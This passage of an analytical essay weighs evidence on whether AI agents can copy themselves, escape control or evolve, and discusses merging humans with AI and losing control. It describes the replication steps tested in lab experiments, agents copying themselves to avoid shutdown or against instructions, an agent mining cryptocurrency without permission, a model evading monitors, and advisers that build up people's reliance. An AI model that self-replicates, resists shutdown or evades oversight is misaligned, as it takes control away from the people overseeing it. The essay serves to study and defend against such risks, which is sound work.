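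The insurance argument depends most on the frequency of failures, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate. Lo and Zhao say that no series of past events matches their definition of a failure, which eliminates every copy that nobody restores. When a data centre goes down today, its operator normally restarts everything that customers pay for, whether or not it benefits anyone else. The closest case so far may be GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after users protested. Those users did choose which model to rescue, but people's attachment to a model is a poor guide to whether it is good for them.

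## Whether AI systems can reproduce without human help, and how to prevent it

Boudry and his critics agree that AI systems able to copy themselves without supervision would be dangerous, but disagree about how close such systems are. Boudry thinks people still control all AI reproduction. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that some have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Tests can settle at least part of this disagreement. The answer also matters for Lo and Zhao's models, in which AI systems stop needing people once they can restore themselves.

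### What independent reproduction takes

A model that people download a million times has reproduced only in the sense that wheat does when a farmer sows it. To reproduce without human help, an AI system would have to:

1. obtain computing power on another machine
2. copy its weights, and the software around them, to that machine
3. start the copy, so that it works even if the original stops
4. pay for the machine, or go on using it without the owner noticing
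5. persist through restarts, updates and attempts to delete it
6. pass on changes, so that copies differ and their own copies inherit the differences.

An AI system can reproduce if it can copy itself and start the copy. For reproduction to continue, the copy needs resources and must keep running long enough to make another. The population can grow this way without heritable changes, but it needs them to evolve.

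Copying the weights is a particular obstacle for agents built on leading closed models such as GPT or Claude. Such an agent is a fairly small program that sends requests to a model on the company's servers. If the agent copies that program, the copy still depends on those servers, and the company can cut off both. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, therefore chose mainly open-weight models, whose copies can run without the original developer.

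### Tests in which people asked for a copy

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, put 32 language models into the same general-purpose agent software and told each agent to replicate itself. They gave each agent login details for a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with its own graphics chip. The agent had to transfer its weights and code, find and install any missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran and answered a greeting. Each agent had ten attempts, with a limit of two hours for the larger models.

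Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, and the best two each succeeded in seven of ten attempts. An agent whose model had 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. These rates are rough because each agent had only ten attempts. An agent that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

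Agents with more generally capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between an agent's success rate and its model's average score on a broad benchmark was 0.69, and the agent software contained nothing designed for replication. To copy itself, an agent mostly has to install programs and fix errors, which customers want coding agents to do well. Developers would therefore find it hard to remove the ability without making the agents less useful.

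The experiment tested whether an AI system could copy itself and start the copy, but it made the other steps of reproduction easy or left them out. The original and the copy were on the same physical server, which the researchers had paid for, and nobody tried to delete the copy.

Palisade Research went further in May 2026, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Its agents had to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, copy a model onto them and start it there. In some runs, the copy then attacked the next machine. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

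This appears to be the "unauthorized self-copying" that Müller and colleagues cite, but the test showed less than that phrase implies. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them the tools and deliberately weak targets. Palisade had no access to the weights of Claude or GPT, which stay on the companies' servers, so the figures for those models measure how well they carry out the steps, not whether they could make independent copies of themselves. The rapid improvement still matters because the task combines several steps.

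### Money and persistence

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the RepliBench benchmark to test the steps of self-replication separately. Its 20 tasks fall into four groups: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto a machine and persisting there. The tasks include simplified versions of buying server time and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025.

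The 2025 models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at replication and persistence. This is consistent with the results of Pan and colleagues, who had prepared the destination and did not test how long a copy would last. The *SOCK* benchmark (2025) defines separate levels for replication and persistence, so a copy that soon disappears doesn't count as persistent.

A system that averages 60 per cent on separate tasks would complete the whole sequence much less often. If it had to complete four steps and had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI points out that a real system would also have to avoid detection throughout. But a system that can retry failed steps would do better than this calculation suggests.

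The evaluator METR has used a stricter standard, which requires a system to earn money and spend it on more computing power. According to Live Science, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining could in principle pay for servers, but taking resources once falls far short of covering the running costs of a growing population of copies.

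### Copying without an instruction

In all the tests described so far, people asked the AI systems to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents a job for which copying was useful. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster of computers and had to keep response times low as demand rose. It could add copies of itself to share the work. The researchers tested 21 models, ten times in each setting, and counted how often an agent made more copies than the job needed.

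Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b were equally able to copy themselves. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies and never more than it needed, while Qwen-2.5-72b made 66 and exceeded its need every time. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies under pressure. Explicit reasoning helped somewhat. Qwen3-32b made too many copies in 80 per cent of trials when it reasoned first and in all of them when it did not.

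The researchers then told the agents not to use more of the cluster's resources, which conflicted with their task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had previously made only the copies it needed, still copied itself in every trial. A written rule can therefore fail when it conflicts with the task, even in a model that otherwise limits its copying.

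These results are better evidence of the agent's inclination to make copies than of its ability to do so. The agent gave one routine command, and the cluster's software made the copies on machines the operator already controlled. Commercial websites add copies of ordinary programs in the same way every day. The excess copies wasted resources, but the operator could have prevented them by setting a fixed limit.

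Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found out that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. This is the best support for what Müller and colleagues say about copying without explicit prompting. But the researchers had set up the test so that a copy would protect the goal, and Boudry could object to it as he did to the blackmail test. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with Müller and colleagues' claim if "spontaneously" excludes copying in experiments designed to make it attractive.

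*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed two studies of autonomous replication and found that they supported opposite conclusions. It rated the evidence "speculative", which describes the quality of the studies, not the likelihood of the danger. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, before Palisade's test. It also notes that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how long it lasts.

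### The newest models

Newer models have more of the relevant skills, though their developers do not always test self-copying directly. OpenAI once listed self-replication among the critical risks in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports capability tests for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no separate test of whether the model can copy itself.

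Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In an internal test of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally to confine agents, Astra beat 10 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat one. OpenAI surrounds this software with further barriers. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at long attack scenarios, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

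GPT-6 Astra seems less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

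The evidence for the six steps is therefore uneven.

| Step | What tests have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | Success at simplified purchases and identity checks, and at entering deliberately weak computers | Repeated success against real providers that look for fraud |
| Copy the weights | Open-weight models can transfer their own files | A leading closed model taking its own weights from its developer |
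| Start the copy | 11 of 32 agents did so in the test by Pan and colleagues | Reliable success on unfamiliar, unprepared machines |
| Pay for or hold resources | Success at some separate, simplified tasks | A system that covers its own costs |
| Persist | Limited success on RepliBench in 2025 | Survival for months while people try to remove it |
| Pass on changes | Agents inherited rewritten code in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Evolution among copies that AI systems made on their own |

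### From one copy to a population

A single successful copy is weak evidence that a population would last. In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1. The same is true of software, where R is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it disappears.

If each copy makes one attempt at Palisade's best success rate of 81 per cent, R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) is 0.81, and the chance of completing ten transfers in a row is only 12 per cent. If each copy makes two attempts at the same rate, R is 1.62 and the population can grow. But Palisade deliberately chose weak targets. If a copy on the real internet lasted 20 days before someone removed it and had a 2 per cent chance of copying itself each day, R would be 0.4 and the population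 would soon die out. Nobody has measured these numbers outside a laboratory.

Growth in the number of copies also does not guarantee evolution, because selection requires heritable differences between them. These differences are more likely to come from an agent's memory and tools than from its weights, because the agent can change its memory and tools while it works. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that expanded their own memories and toolsets. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. However, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. An agent would pass on changes of this kind if it copied its memory and tools along with its weights.

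No published test has yet combined self-copying, heritable differences and survival over many generations. Self-copying could allow uncontrolled evolution, as Müller and colleagues argue, but it has not yet done so, as Boudry notes.

### Worms and viruses

Boudry bases the arms race he expects on computer viruses, which he calls the closest analogue to feral AI. Some viruses change their own code to avoid recognition, but defenders have updated their software long before every computer became infected. In his view, decades of this contest have produced nothing truly catastrophic.

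In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. A researcher stopped the main outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked for. A month later, malware called NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a US government estimate. Both exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already released a fix for, so much of the damage came from computers that nobody had updated.

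These outbreaks are good evidence that societies can survive software that copies itself, but weaker evidence about software that evolves. A virus that rewrites its own code usually changes how the code looks but not what it does. Farmer and Belin observed that random changes to a virus's function nearly always break it. Human programmers write the improved versions. Viruses have therefore copied themselves in enormous numbers for decades with very little open-ended evolution.

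In one respect, its size, an AI system would be much easier to contain than a worm. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and reached most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The weight file in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as large, and would take 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy would then need expensive chips to run. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that such transfers would produce suspicious traffic on a monitored network, and one said that copying something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not currently feasible. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve. The 14-billion-weight model that copied itself in Pan's test compresses to less than ten gigabytes, and many gaming computers can run it.

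In other respects an AI system would be harder to contain. An agent can try another way in after a failure, which WannaCry could not do once owners had fixed the flaw it used. In a laboratory test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. Defenders can use the same ability, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. But whoever finds a flaw can use it immediately, while a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it.

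Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved itself so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond. He finds this very implausible. Even if he is right, a series of outbreaks on the scale of NotPetya, each harder to stop than the last, would be reason enough to prevent self-copying.

### Thresholds, records and permits

As part of the central control they want, Müller and colleagues would treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) as genetic material. Rana and Singh, of the Indian Council of Medical Research, argue in their July 2026 letter that regulators can't enforce this without a way to recognise a system that is able to evolve. They propose assessing five properties:

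- replication: whether the system can create new instances on its own
- heredity: whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist in later instances
- variation: whether anything rewrites, fine-tunes or merges those parts
- selection: whether rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or evasion of controls affect which variants continue
- access: whether the system can reach browsers, cloud services, robots or the workings of an institution.

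Some ordinary products are already close to being evolvable. A coding agent that keeps notes, edits its own instructions, competes for customers and has a browser has every property on the list except autonomous replication. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. Control over copying is often the only remaining barrier to evolution, so it deserves the most protection.

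Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records, covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and the models used to score behaviour in training. If a hidden defect were found in one system, these records would show which others had inherited it. Geneticists used dairy breeders' pedigrees in a similar way to trace the fatal Holstein mutation to one bull. Voluntary records are unlikely to be enough, since many developers on Hugging Face do not record a model's parent.

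Rana and Singh would allow the release of an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. It would have to run in an isolated environment while an independent system logged its risky actions. Each variant would need a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance, including in unfamiliar conditions.

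These conditions are called thresholds, but none contains a number. The ban on unsupervised self-deployment also needs an exception or a clearer definition, because companies want software that adds copies of itself when demand rises, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A regulator could allow up to a fixed number of copies on the company's own account and forbid any others. Regulators could also estimate R in a closed network and refuse permission well before it reached 1. Signatures have another limit, since they stop copies only on machines that check them, and a hijacked computer would not check.

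For closed models, the main concern is theft or escape of the weights. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra, restricts access to them and monitors every internal use in which the model has tools, with staff on call who can stop a job. The company found that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Encryption and access controls don't depend on detecting the model's intentions, so they can still work when monitoring fails.

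### Whether imperfect control backfires

Control that misses some copies of an AI system favours the copies that evade it, just as incomplete antibiotic treatment favours resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues say that only control that is "100% efficient" would avoid this, and Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

But control can succeed without being perfect. Vaccination never reached everyone, yet it wiped out smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated. Health workers found each case and vaccinated the people around it, which kept R below 1 until the chains of infection ended. The virus did not evolve resistance to the vaccine before then.

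The danger of evasion depends on how many copies appear before an outbreak ends. If R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.5, an outbreak that begins with one copy adds one more on average before it dies out. If R is 0.9, it adds nine. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 has a change that lets it escape deletion. Such a copy appears in about one outbreak in 1,000 if R is 0.5, and in about nine in 1,000 if R is 0.9. Keeping R only just below 1 therefore leaves many more chances for evasion to evolve than keeping it well below 1. A quick response to the first copies does more good than a much larger effort later.

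Smallpox was easier to eradicate than a rogue AI system would be, because its victims had visible symptoms and it had no animal hosts. Software can sit unnoticed on a disk for years. An intelligent agent might also work out why its copies were disappearing and deliberately change them, which would make evasion much more common than one in 1,000. What it learned would be passed on only if some copies survived or shared it with others. Cutting communication between copies may therefore matter as much as deleting them.

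The comparison with antibiotic resistance applies mainly to AI systems that are already reproducing outside human control. If safeguards prevent the first unauthorised copy, there is no population in which resistance could evolve. However, developers may still accidentally produce agents that can bypass these safeguards if they select agents for getting around obstacles.

### Models that anyone can copy

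Open-weight models are the hardest case for all of these proposals because their weights are already public, so an AI does not have to steal them or escape from a company. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that developers cannot repair weaknesses in copies they no longer host. Open models accounted for about a third of use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, according to data cited by Liu and colleagues.

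AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the gap stays that size, restricting closed models will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months. That delay has some value because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models can exploit them.

A developer could also test a model for self-copying before publishing its weights and hold it back if R came too close to 1. The result could become outdated, because other people can improve the agent software around a published model, as Pan and colleagues did when they got better results than the companies had reported. Testing also would not affect models that are already public. The Boudry proposal to ban self-replicating agents has a similar limit, because any good open coding agent can become one if somebody tells it to copy itself.

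Access to hardware can be controlled even when a model's weights cannot be recalled. Large models need chips that are mostly in data centres, whose operators can check who is renting them, limit how quickly a new account grows and cut off customers who do not pay. These measures would stop any system that can't pass as a legitimate business, regardless of which model it descends from. They do little about a model small enough to run unnoticed on a hijacked home computer.

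## Whether humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary unit

An AI system that can't copy itself could still spread if parents passed it on to their children. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could then become a single unit of evolution, much as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. Biologists call such an event a major evolutionary transition. The term covers changes in the unit that evolves and in how living things store and pass on inherited information.

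### Two kinds of transition

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith noted in *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995) that theory gives no reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. They suggested that the increases that did occur may have come through a series of major transitions. Szathmáry later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*.

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of change. One is a change in how information is stored and transmitted. Language, for example, lets people pass on an unlimited number of ideas without changing their genes. The other is a change in individuality, when units that used to reproduce separately begin to reproduce as one. An animal's cells, for example, descend from cells that lived alone, but most of them now leave no descendants outside the body. Many transitions involve both.

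In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for a new individual. Its parts must have lost the ability to reproduce on their own, and they must conflict so little that the whole can be treated as having a single interest. Beans and the soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen meet neither condition. The plants can reproduce without the bacteria, and some bacteria take the plant's sugar but give little back.

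Biologists disagree about whether humans have already been through a major transition. Szathmáry counts societies with language as one. West and colleagues count only transitions in individuality, so they exclude language and conclude that humans have not made one.

### From two microbes to one cell

Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells. Each has a nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, and nearly all have mitochondria, which supply energy. These cells arose roughly two billion years ago from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, another kind of microbe. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) think this partnership was probably loose and opportunistic at first, and perhaps hostile.

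The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, which passed it on to its daughter cells. The bacterium could then leave more descendants only by helping its host reproduce. West and colleagues regard this kind of inheritance as a powerful way to remove conflict. They report that bacteria that evolved from parasites into helpful partners also tended to lose the ability to spread between unrelated hosts.

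The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes or passed them to the nucleus. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes, and about 99 per cent of the kinds of protein it uses are encoded in the nucleus. Mitochondria can't reproduce outside a cell, and hardly any complex cells can live without them.

### Rainey's argument

Selection can act on pairs or groups only if their offspring resemble them. But a new partnership has no mechanism to ensure this, and selection seems to be the only process that could build such a mechanism. Rainey proposes that the environment can ensure the resemblance at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

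To demonstrate this, his laboratory put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Every two days the researchers discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, took over every well. When they picked the communities closest to an even mix, which glowed yellow, the mixture lasted all 35 rounds. The bacteria had no means of staying together, but the wells and the researchers made the communities reproduce as units.

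Rainey expected that partners selected in this way would eventually evolve their own means of staying together. *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. Researchers gave yeast cells two self-copying pieces of DNA, one red and one green, and selected yellow cells. At first, yellow cells seldom had yellow offspring, but over 70 cycles they began to do so reliably because the two pieces had joined into one.

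The yeast experiment is good evidence that selection can give a partnership the heredity it lacks, but much weaker evidence about people and AI. The experiment involved two pieces of DNA, which can join physically, and the researchers selected yellow cells throughout. Seventy generations would also take humans nearly 2,000 years.

Laws or customs would be the scaffold for humans. Rainey imagines a rule requiring everyone to have a personal AI and parents to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit an AI as well as genes, without the AI having to be encoded in those genes.

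Rainey and Hochberg also consider a worldwide AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply bodies, energy and reproduction. But if everyone is paired with the same AI, selection has no different pairings to act on.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this limit. An AI system that persists without reproducing can affect which people have more children, but it doesn't form a new individual with them. He describes two ways a new individual could form. AI lineages that reproduce by themselves might form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did, or families might hand AI down. He calls this second route an autogenic transition, in which something a lineage produced becomes an inherited part of it. His aim is to work out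 how people could recognise such a transition. He does not predict that one will happen, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear.

### A child who inherits an AI

For natural selection to act on pairs of people and AI systems, three things would have to be true:

1. The person and the AI reproduce together, so that each new child receives a copy of the AI.
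2. Pairs differ in ways that affect how many children they have.
3. Children keep the AI they inherit, so that their pairing resembles their parents'.

Suppose a girl receives a copy of the assistant that has managed her mother's health, money and appointments for twenty years. It helps to raise her, adapts to her and is later passed on to her own children. This would satisfy the first condition. The second is plausible too, because one family's AI might help its members find partners while another's takes up so much of their time that they have little left to meet anyone. The Max Planck Institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists choice of partner among the things AI already influences.

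The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the girl has a 5 per cent chance each year of switching to a different AI, she has only a 24 per cent chance of still having the family's AI at 28. The chance that it lasts for two such generations is about 6 per cent.

Most families also don't own the model behind their assistant. They could pass on its notes and settings, but the company that owns the model would keep replacing it for everyone at once, which wouldn't make one family differ from another. A family could keep its own copy of an open-weight model, but few people would want to rely on one that was 28 years old.

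Most children would also have two parents, each with an AI. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, because two lineages in the same child could compete at the child's expense. But this creates another conflict. Mitochondria usually pass through a plant's seeds and not its pollen, so mitochondrial genes can spread by making the plant unable to produce pollen. Similarly, if only mothers passed on their AIs, selection could favour versions that helped daughters at their brothers' expense, because sons would not pass them on.

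Selection among families would also be very slow. In the earlier example, the variant with a 10 per cent advantage needed 49 rounds, which would take about 1,400 years at 28 years per generation. Rainey calls transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", but this can apply only to their beginning. A government could impose the copying rule within a few years, while an integrated individual would probably take many centuries to evolve. The AI could change much faster by learning, but then most of the change would come from learning rather than from selection between families.

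### Companies that have offspring

Companies could get around this slowness. Rainey points out that companies vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and markets would favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful offspring.

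Restaurant chains already copy their practices through operating manuals, but AI could copy much more, including judgements nobody has written down. If successful companies produced new ones every year, 49 rounds of this would take 49 years. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

This is a more realistic prospect than the family AI, but it is less of a merger. The workers join by being hired, can leave, and have children whether or not the company does well. The company and its AI would reproduce as a unit, with people as replaceable parts.

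### Hammers, herds and cities

One objection is that tools, cities and writing have also shaped human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual. Dairy farming, for example, changed human genes without making farmers and their tools one organism. In several herding populations, adults who could digest milk left more children, and the ability became common.

Rainey uses hammers to discuss the objection. He replies that AI can learn from people and respond to them in real time, so dependence could grow much faster. This is a reason to expect quick change, but learning doesn't make something part of an individual. Mitochondria are part of us even though they don't learn, and an AI tutor could learn a great deal from a school's pupils without any of them inheriting the tutor. His 2026 article answers the objection better by arguing that ordinary tools remain part of the environment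 because no stable rule of inheritance joins them to parents and offspring.

Even that answer may be too broad. Herding families have passed cattle to their children for thousands of years. Both the people and the cattle reproduce, and herds differ, so this roughly meets all three conditions. Yet a family and its herd are still separate. Families buy and sell cattle, and the people and the cattle could each reproduce without the other. Inherited partnerships are therefore fairly easy to form, much easier than new individuals.

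| Partnership | Does it pass from parent to offspring? | Can each side reproduce without the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cell and mitochondria | Yes | Almost never |
| Aphid and the *Buchnera* bacteria inside it | Yes | No |
| Bean plant and soil bacteria | No, each plant acquires its own | Yes |
| Herding family and cattle | Often, but families also trade them | Yes |
| Person and AI assistant today | Rarely | People can, and companies copy the AI |
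| Person and AI under Rainey's rule | Yes | People can at first, but the AI depends on them |

Writing resembles the kind of evolutionary transition that changes how information is stored. Cities make people depend on one another, and Carmel's *Human societal development* (2023) asks whether society is becoming an individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, which discusses Carmel's question, points out that people can become inseparable from their society even if the society can't reproduce. Societies expand and imitate one another, but they don't produce offspring as bee colonies do.

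Greater reliance on AI is not evidence of a merger. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) also distinguishes sharing a mind from evolving as a unit. He describes five levels of integration, from using AI for single tasks to a shared memory that person and AI both maintain and revise. He considers the first two levels common today and the last not established. A person who can't find the way without a navigation app is still using an external aid.

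### Merger or replacement

Müller and colleagues warn of a transition in which AI dominates. This could happen without a merger. If AI lineages can reproduce by themselves, they can spread whether or not people do. But an AI that passes only from parents to children spreads less if its users die young or have no children. This dependence gives people some protection, as mutual dependence does in Lo and Zhao's models, but only as long as the AI has no other way to spread.

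Rainey gives cancer that passes between animals as an example of a product that escaped its lineage. A tumour that arose in one dog thousands of years ago still spreads today as living cells, mainly during mating. A similar cancer has killed most of the Tasmanian devils in many areas. These tumours came from the animals' own bodies but don't need their hosts to have healthy young, and AI's human origin would not make it safe either.

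An AI that families inherited but that could also copy itself across the internet would be selected both for being passed down and for spreading online. Copying could take hours, while inheritance takes decades, so selection would mostly favour whatever helped it spread online. Preventing AI from copying itself would therefore help keep a merger possible, as well as guard against AI replacing humans.

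### What the parts control

An animal dies within minutes if its mitochondria stop working, but mitochondria don't control the cell. The nucleus directs most of what they do, and cells break down faulty ones. Rainey argues that people could likewise become essential to a merged unit with AI without controlling it, because evolution doesn't guarantee that the lineage that begins a transition will be in charge at the end.

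But the history of the cell doesn't show which partner would take charge. The archaeon was the host, and its descendants include the nucleus. In a merger between a family and AI, humans would be the hosts and would do the reproducing, so one could equally well compare them to the archaeon. Rainey's conclusion depends on AI being better placed than human institutions to coordinate information, and the history of cells can't support that claim. Unlike microbes, people can also foresee the danger and pass laws against it.

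At first, the people who wrote the copying rule would have more control than families or the AI. Rainey worries that states or religious groups could serve their own aims by altering what parents pass on. Control would be harder to recover once children needed the inherited AI to get an education, a job or medical care. Parents might still have a legal right to refuse it, but using that right would harm their children.

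Hochberg says the change would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, the parts don't always benefit when the whole does. A honeybee colony can thrive while nearly all of its workers die without offspring. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the aim as close cooperation with AI that also preserves human agency. If Rainey is right that every known transition reduced the parts' autonomy, merging with AI would not fully preserve that agency. People could still cooperate closely with AI without becoming a single unit with it, for example by letting each child choose a new assistant and change it at any time.

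## What losing human control would consist of

Rainey thinks people could merge with AI into a single unit and be essential to it without controlling it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it, for example if AI systems accidentally disrupt the food supply. Whether people have control also depends on which people and what level are considered. A clerk may be unable to change the software she uses, although her employer could replace it tomorrow.

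### Five abilities

Control over an AI system involves at least the abilities to understand what it does, set its aims, refuse its advice, correct it, and stop it without unacceptable losses. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan could lose any one of these abilities and keep the others.

| Ability | How the bank could lose it | What the bank could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand it | The system predicts defaults well, but nobody can tell why it turned down a particular baker | Test it on past applicants, overrule it, retrain it or return to the old formula |
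| Set its aims | The supplier trains it only to avoid defaults, but the bank wants to lend more to new firms | Follow its reasoning, reject its advice, have errors fixed or cancel the contract |
| Refuse its advice | Loan officers have 30 seconds per file and must justify every disagreement in writing | Directors can study it, change its aims, retrain it or switch it off |
| Correct it | Every attempt to fix its bias against people who have just moved makes it misjudge someone else | Overrule it in those cases or stop using it |
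| Stop it at a bearable cost | The last loan officers have retired | Inspect it, change its aims, overrule it in some cases and retrain it |

To keep control, people need both the authority to overrule a system and the capacity to use it. Five officers who can each check 20 files a day can examine only 2 per cent of 5,000 applications in a day, even if they have the legal right to overrule the system on all of them. Chin and colleagues call the missing capacity "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough possible responses to deal with any obstacle that arises.

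Losing one ability does not always mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A bank that can easily stop its lending system does not need to understand every decision. If it can't stop the system, it depends much more on its ability to find and correct mistakes.

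### How losing control of information weakens decisions

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control over information, meaning what people see and believe, is part of sensing. People can lose this control while keeping every formal power to decide.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, the system accepts 600, and 12 of those default. The directors see that 98 per cent of borrowers repaid. They don't see that 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid, because nobody lent to them. The directors could correct the system but see no reason to. If the bank lent to 20 rejected applicants picked at random, about 15 would repay and the mistake would be obvious.

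Elections have the same weakness. In the Noema interview, Harari points out that rulers who control the courts and the media can keep holding and winning them. Citizens still vote, but they have lost the independent information that would help them correct the government's mistakes.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an AI that only gives advice could gain control over decisions. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance becomes

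(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds and eventually 83 per cent of the time. If the messages then stop building reliance, it takes about 34 rounds to halve.

Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round does best by building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, building reliance is never worthwhile in sessions of fifteen rounds but is in sessions of sixteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but checking each message for bad advice does not, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

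Oberman's model measures what a person could still be sure of achieving if her adviser turned against her, so relying on even a perfectly honest navigator counts as a loss of power. The model doesn't cover changes in what people want, or people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who gets an odd suggestion and guesses that there is traffic ahead.

### A ruler who chooses from a list

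Harari imagines an algorithm that warns a prime minister of a financial crisis and tells her what to do. It cannot explain why, because no human brain could analyse all the data. She remains in office, but he says the algorithm is "running the show". The news site The Sociable quotes a similar warning he gave in 2024 at a summit of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. He guessed that about 1 per cent of people really understand the financial system and asked what would happen if AI made it so complicated that nobody did.

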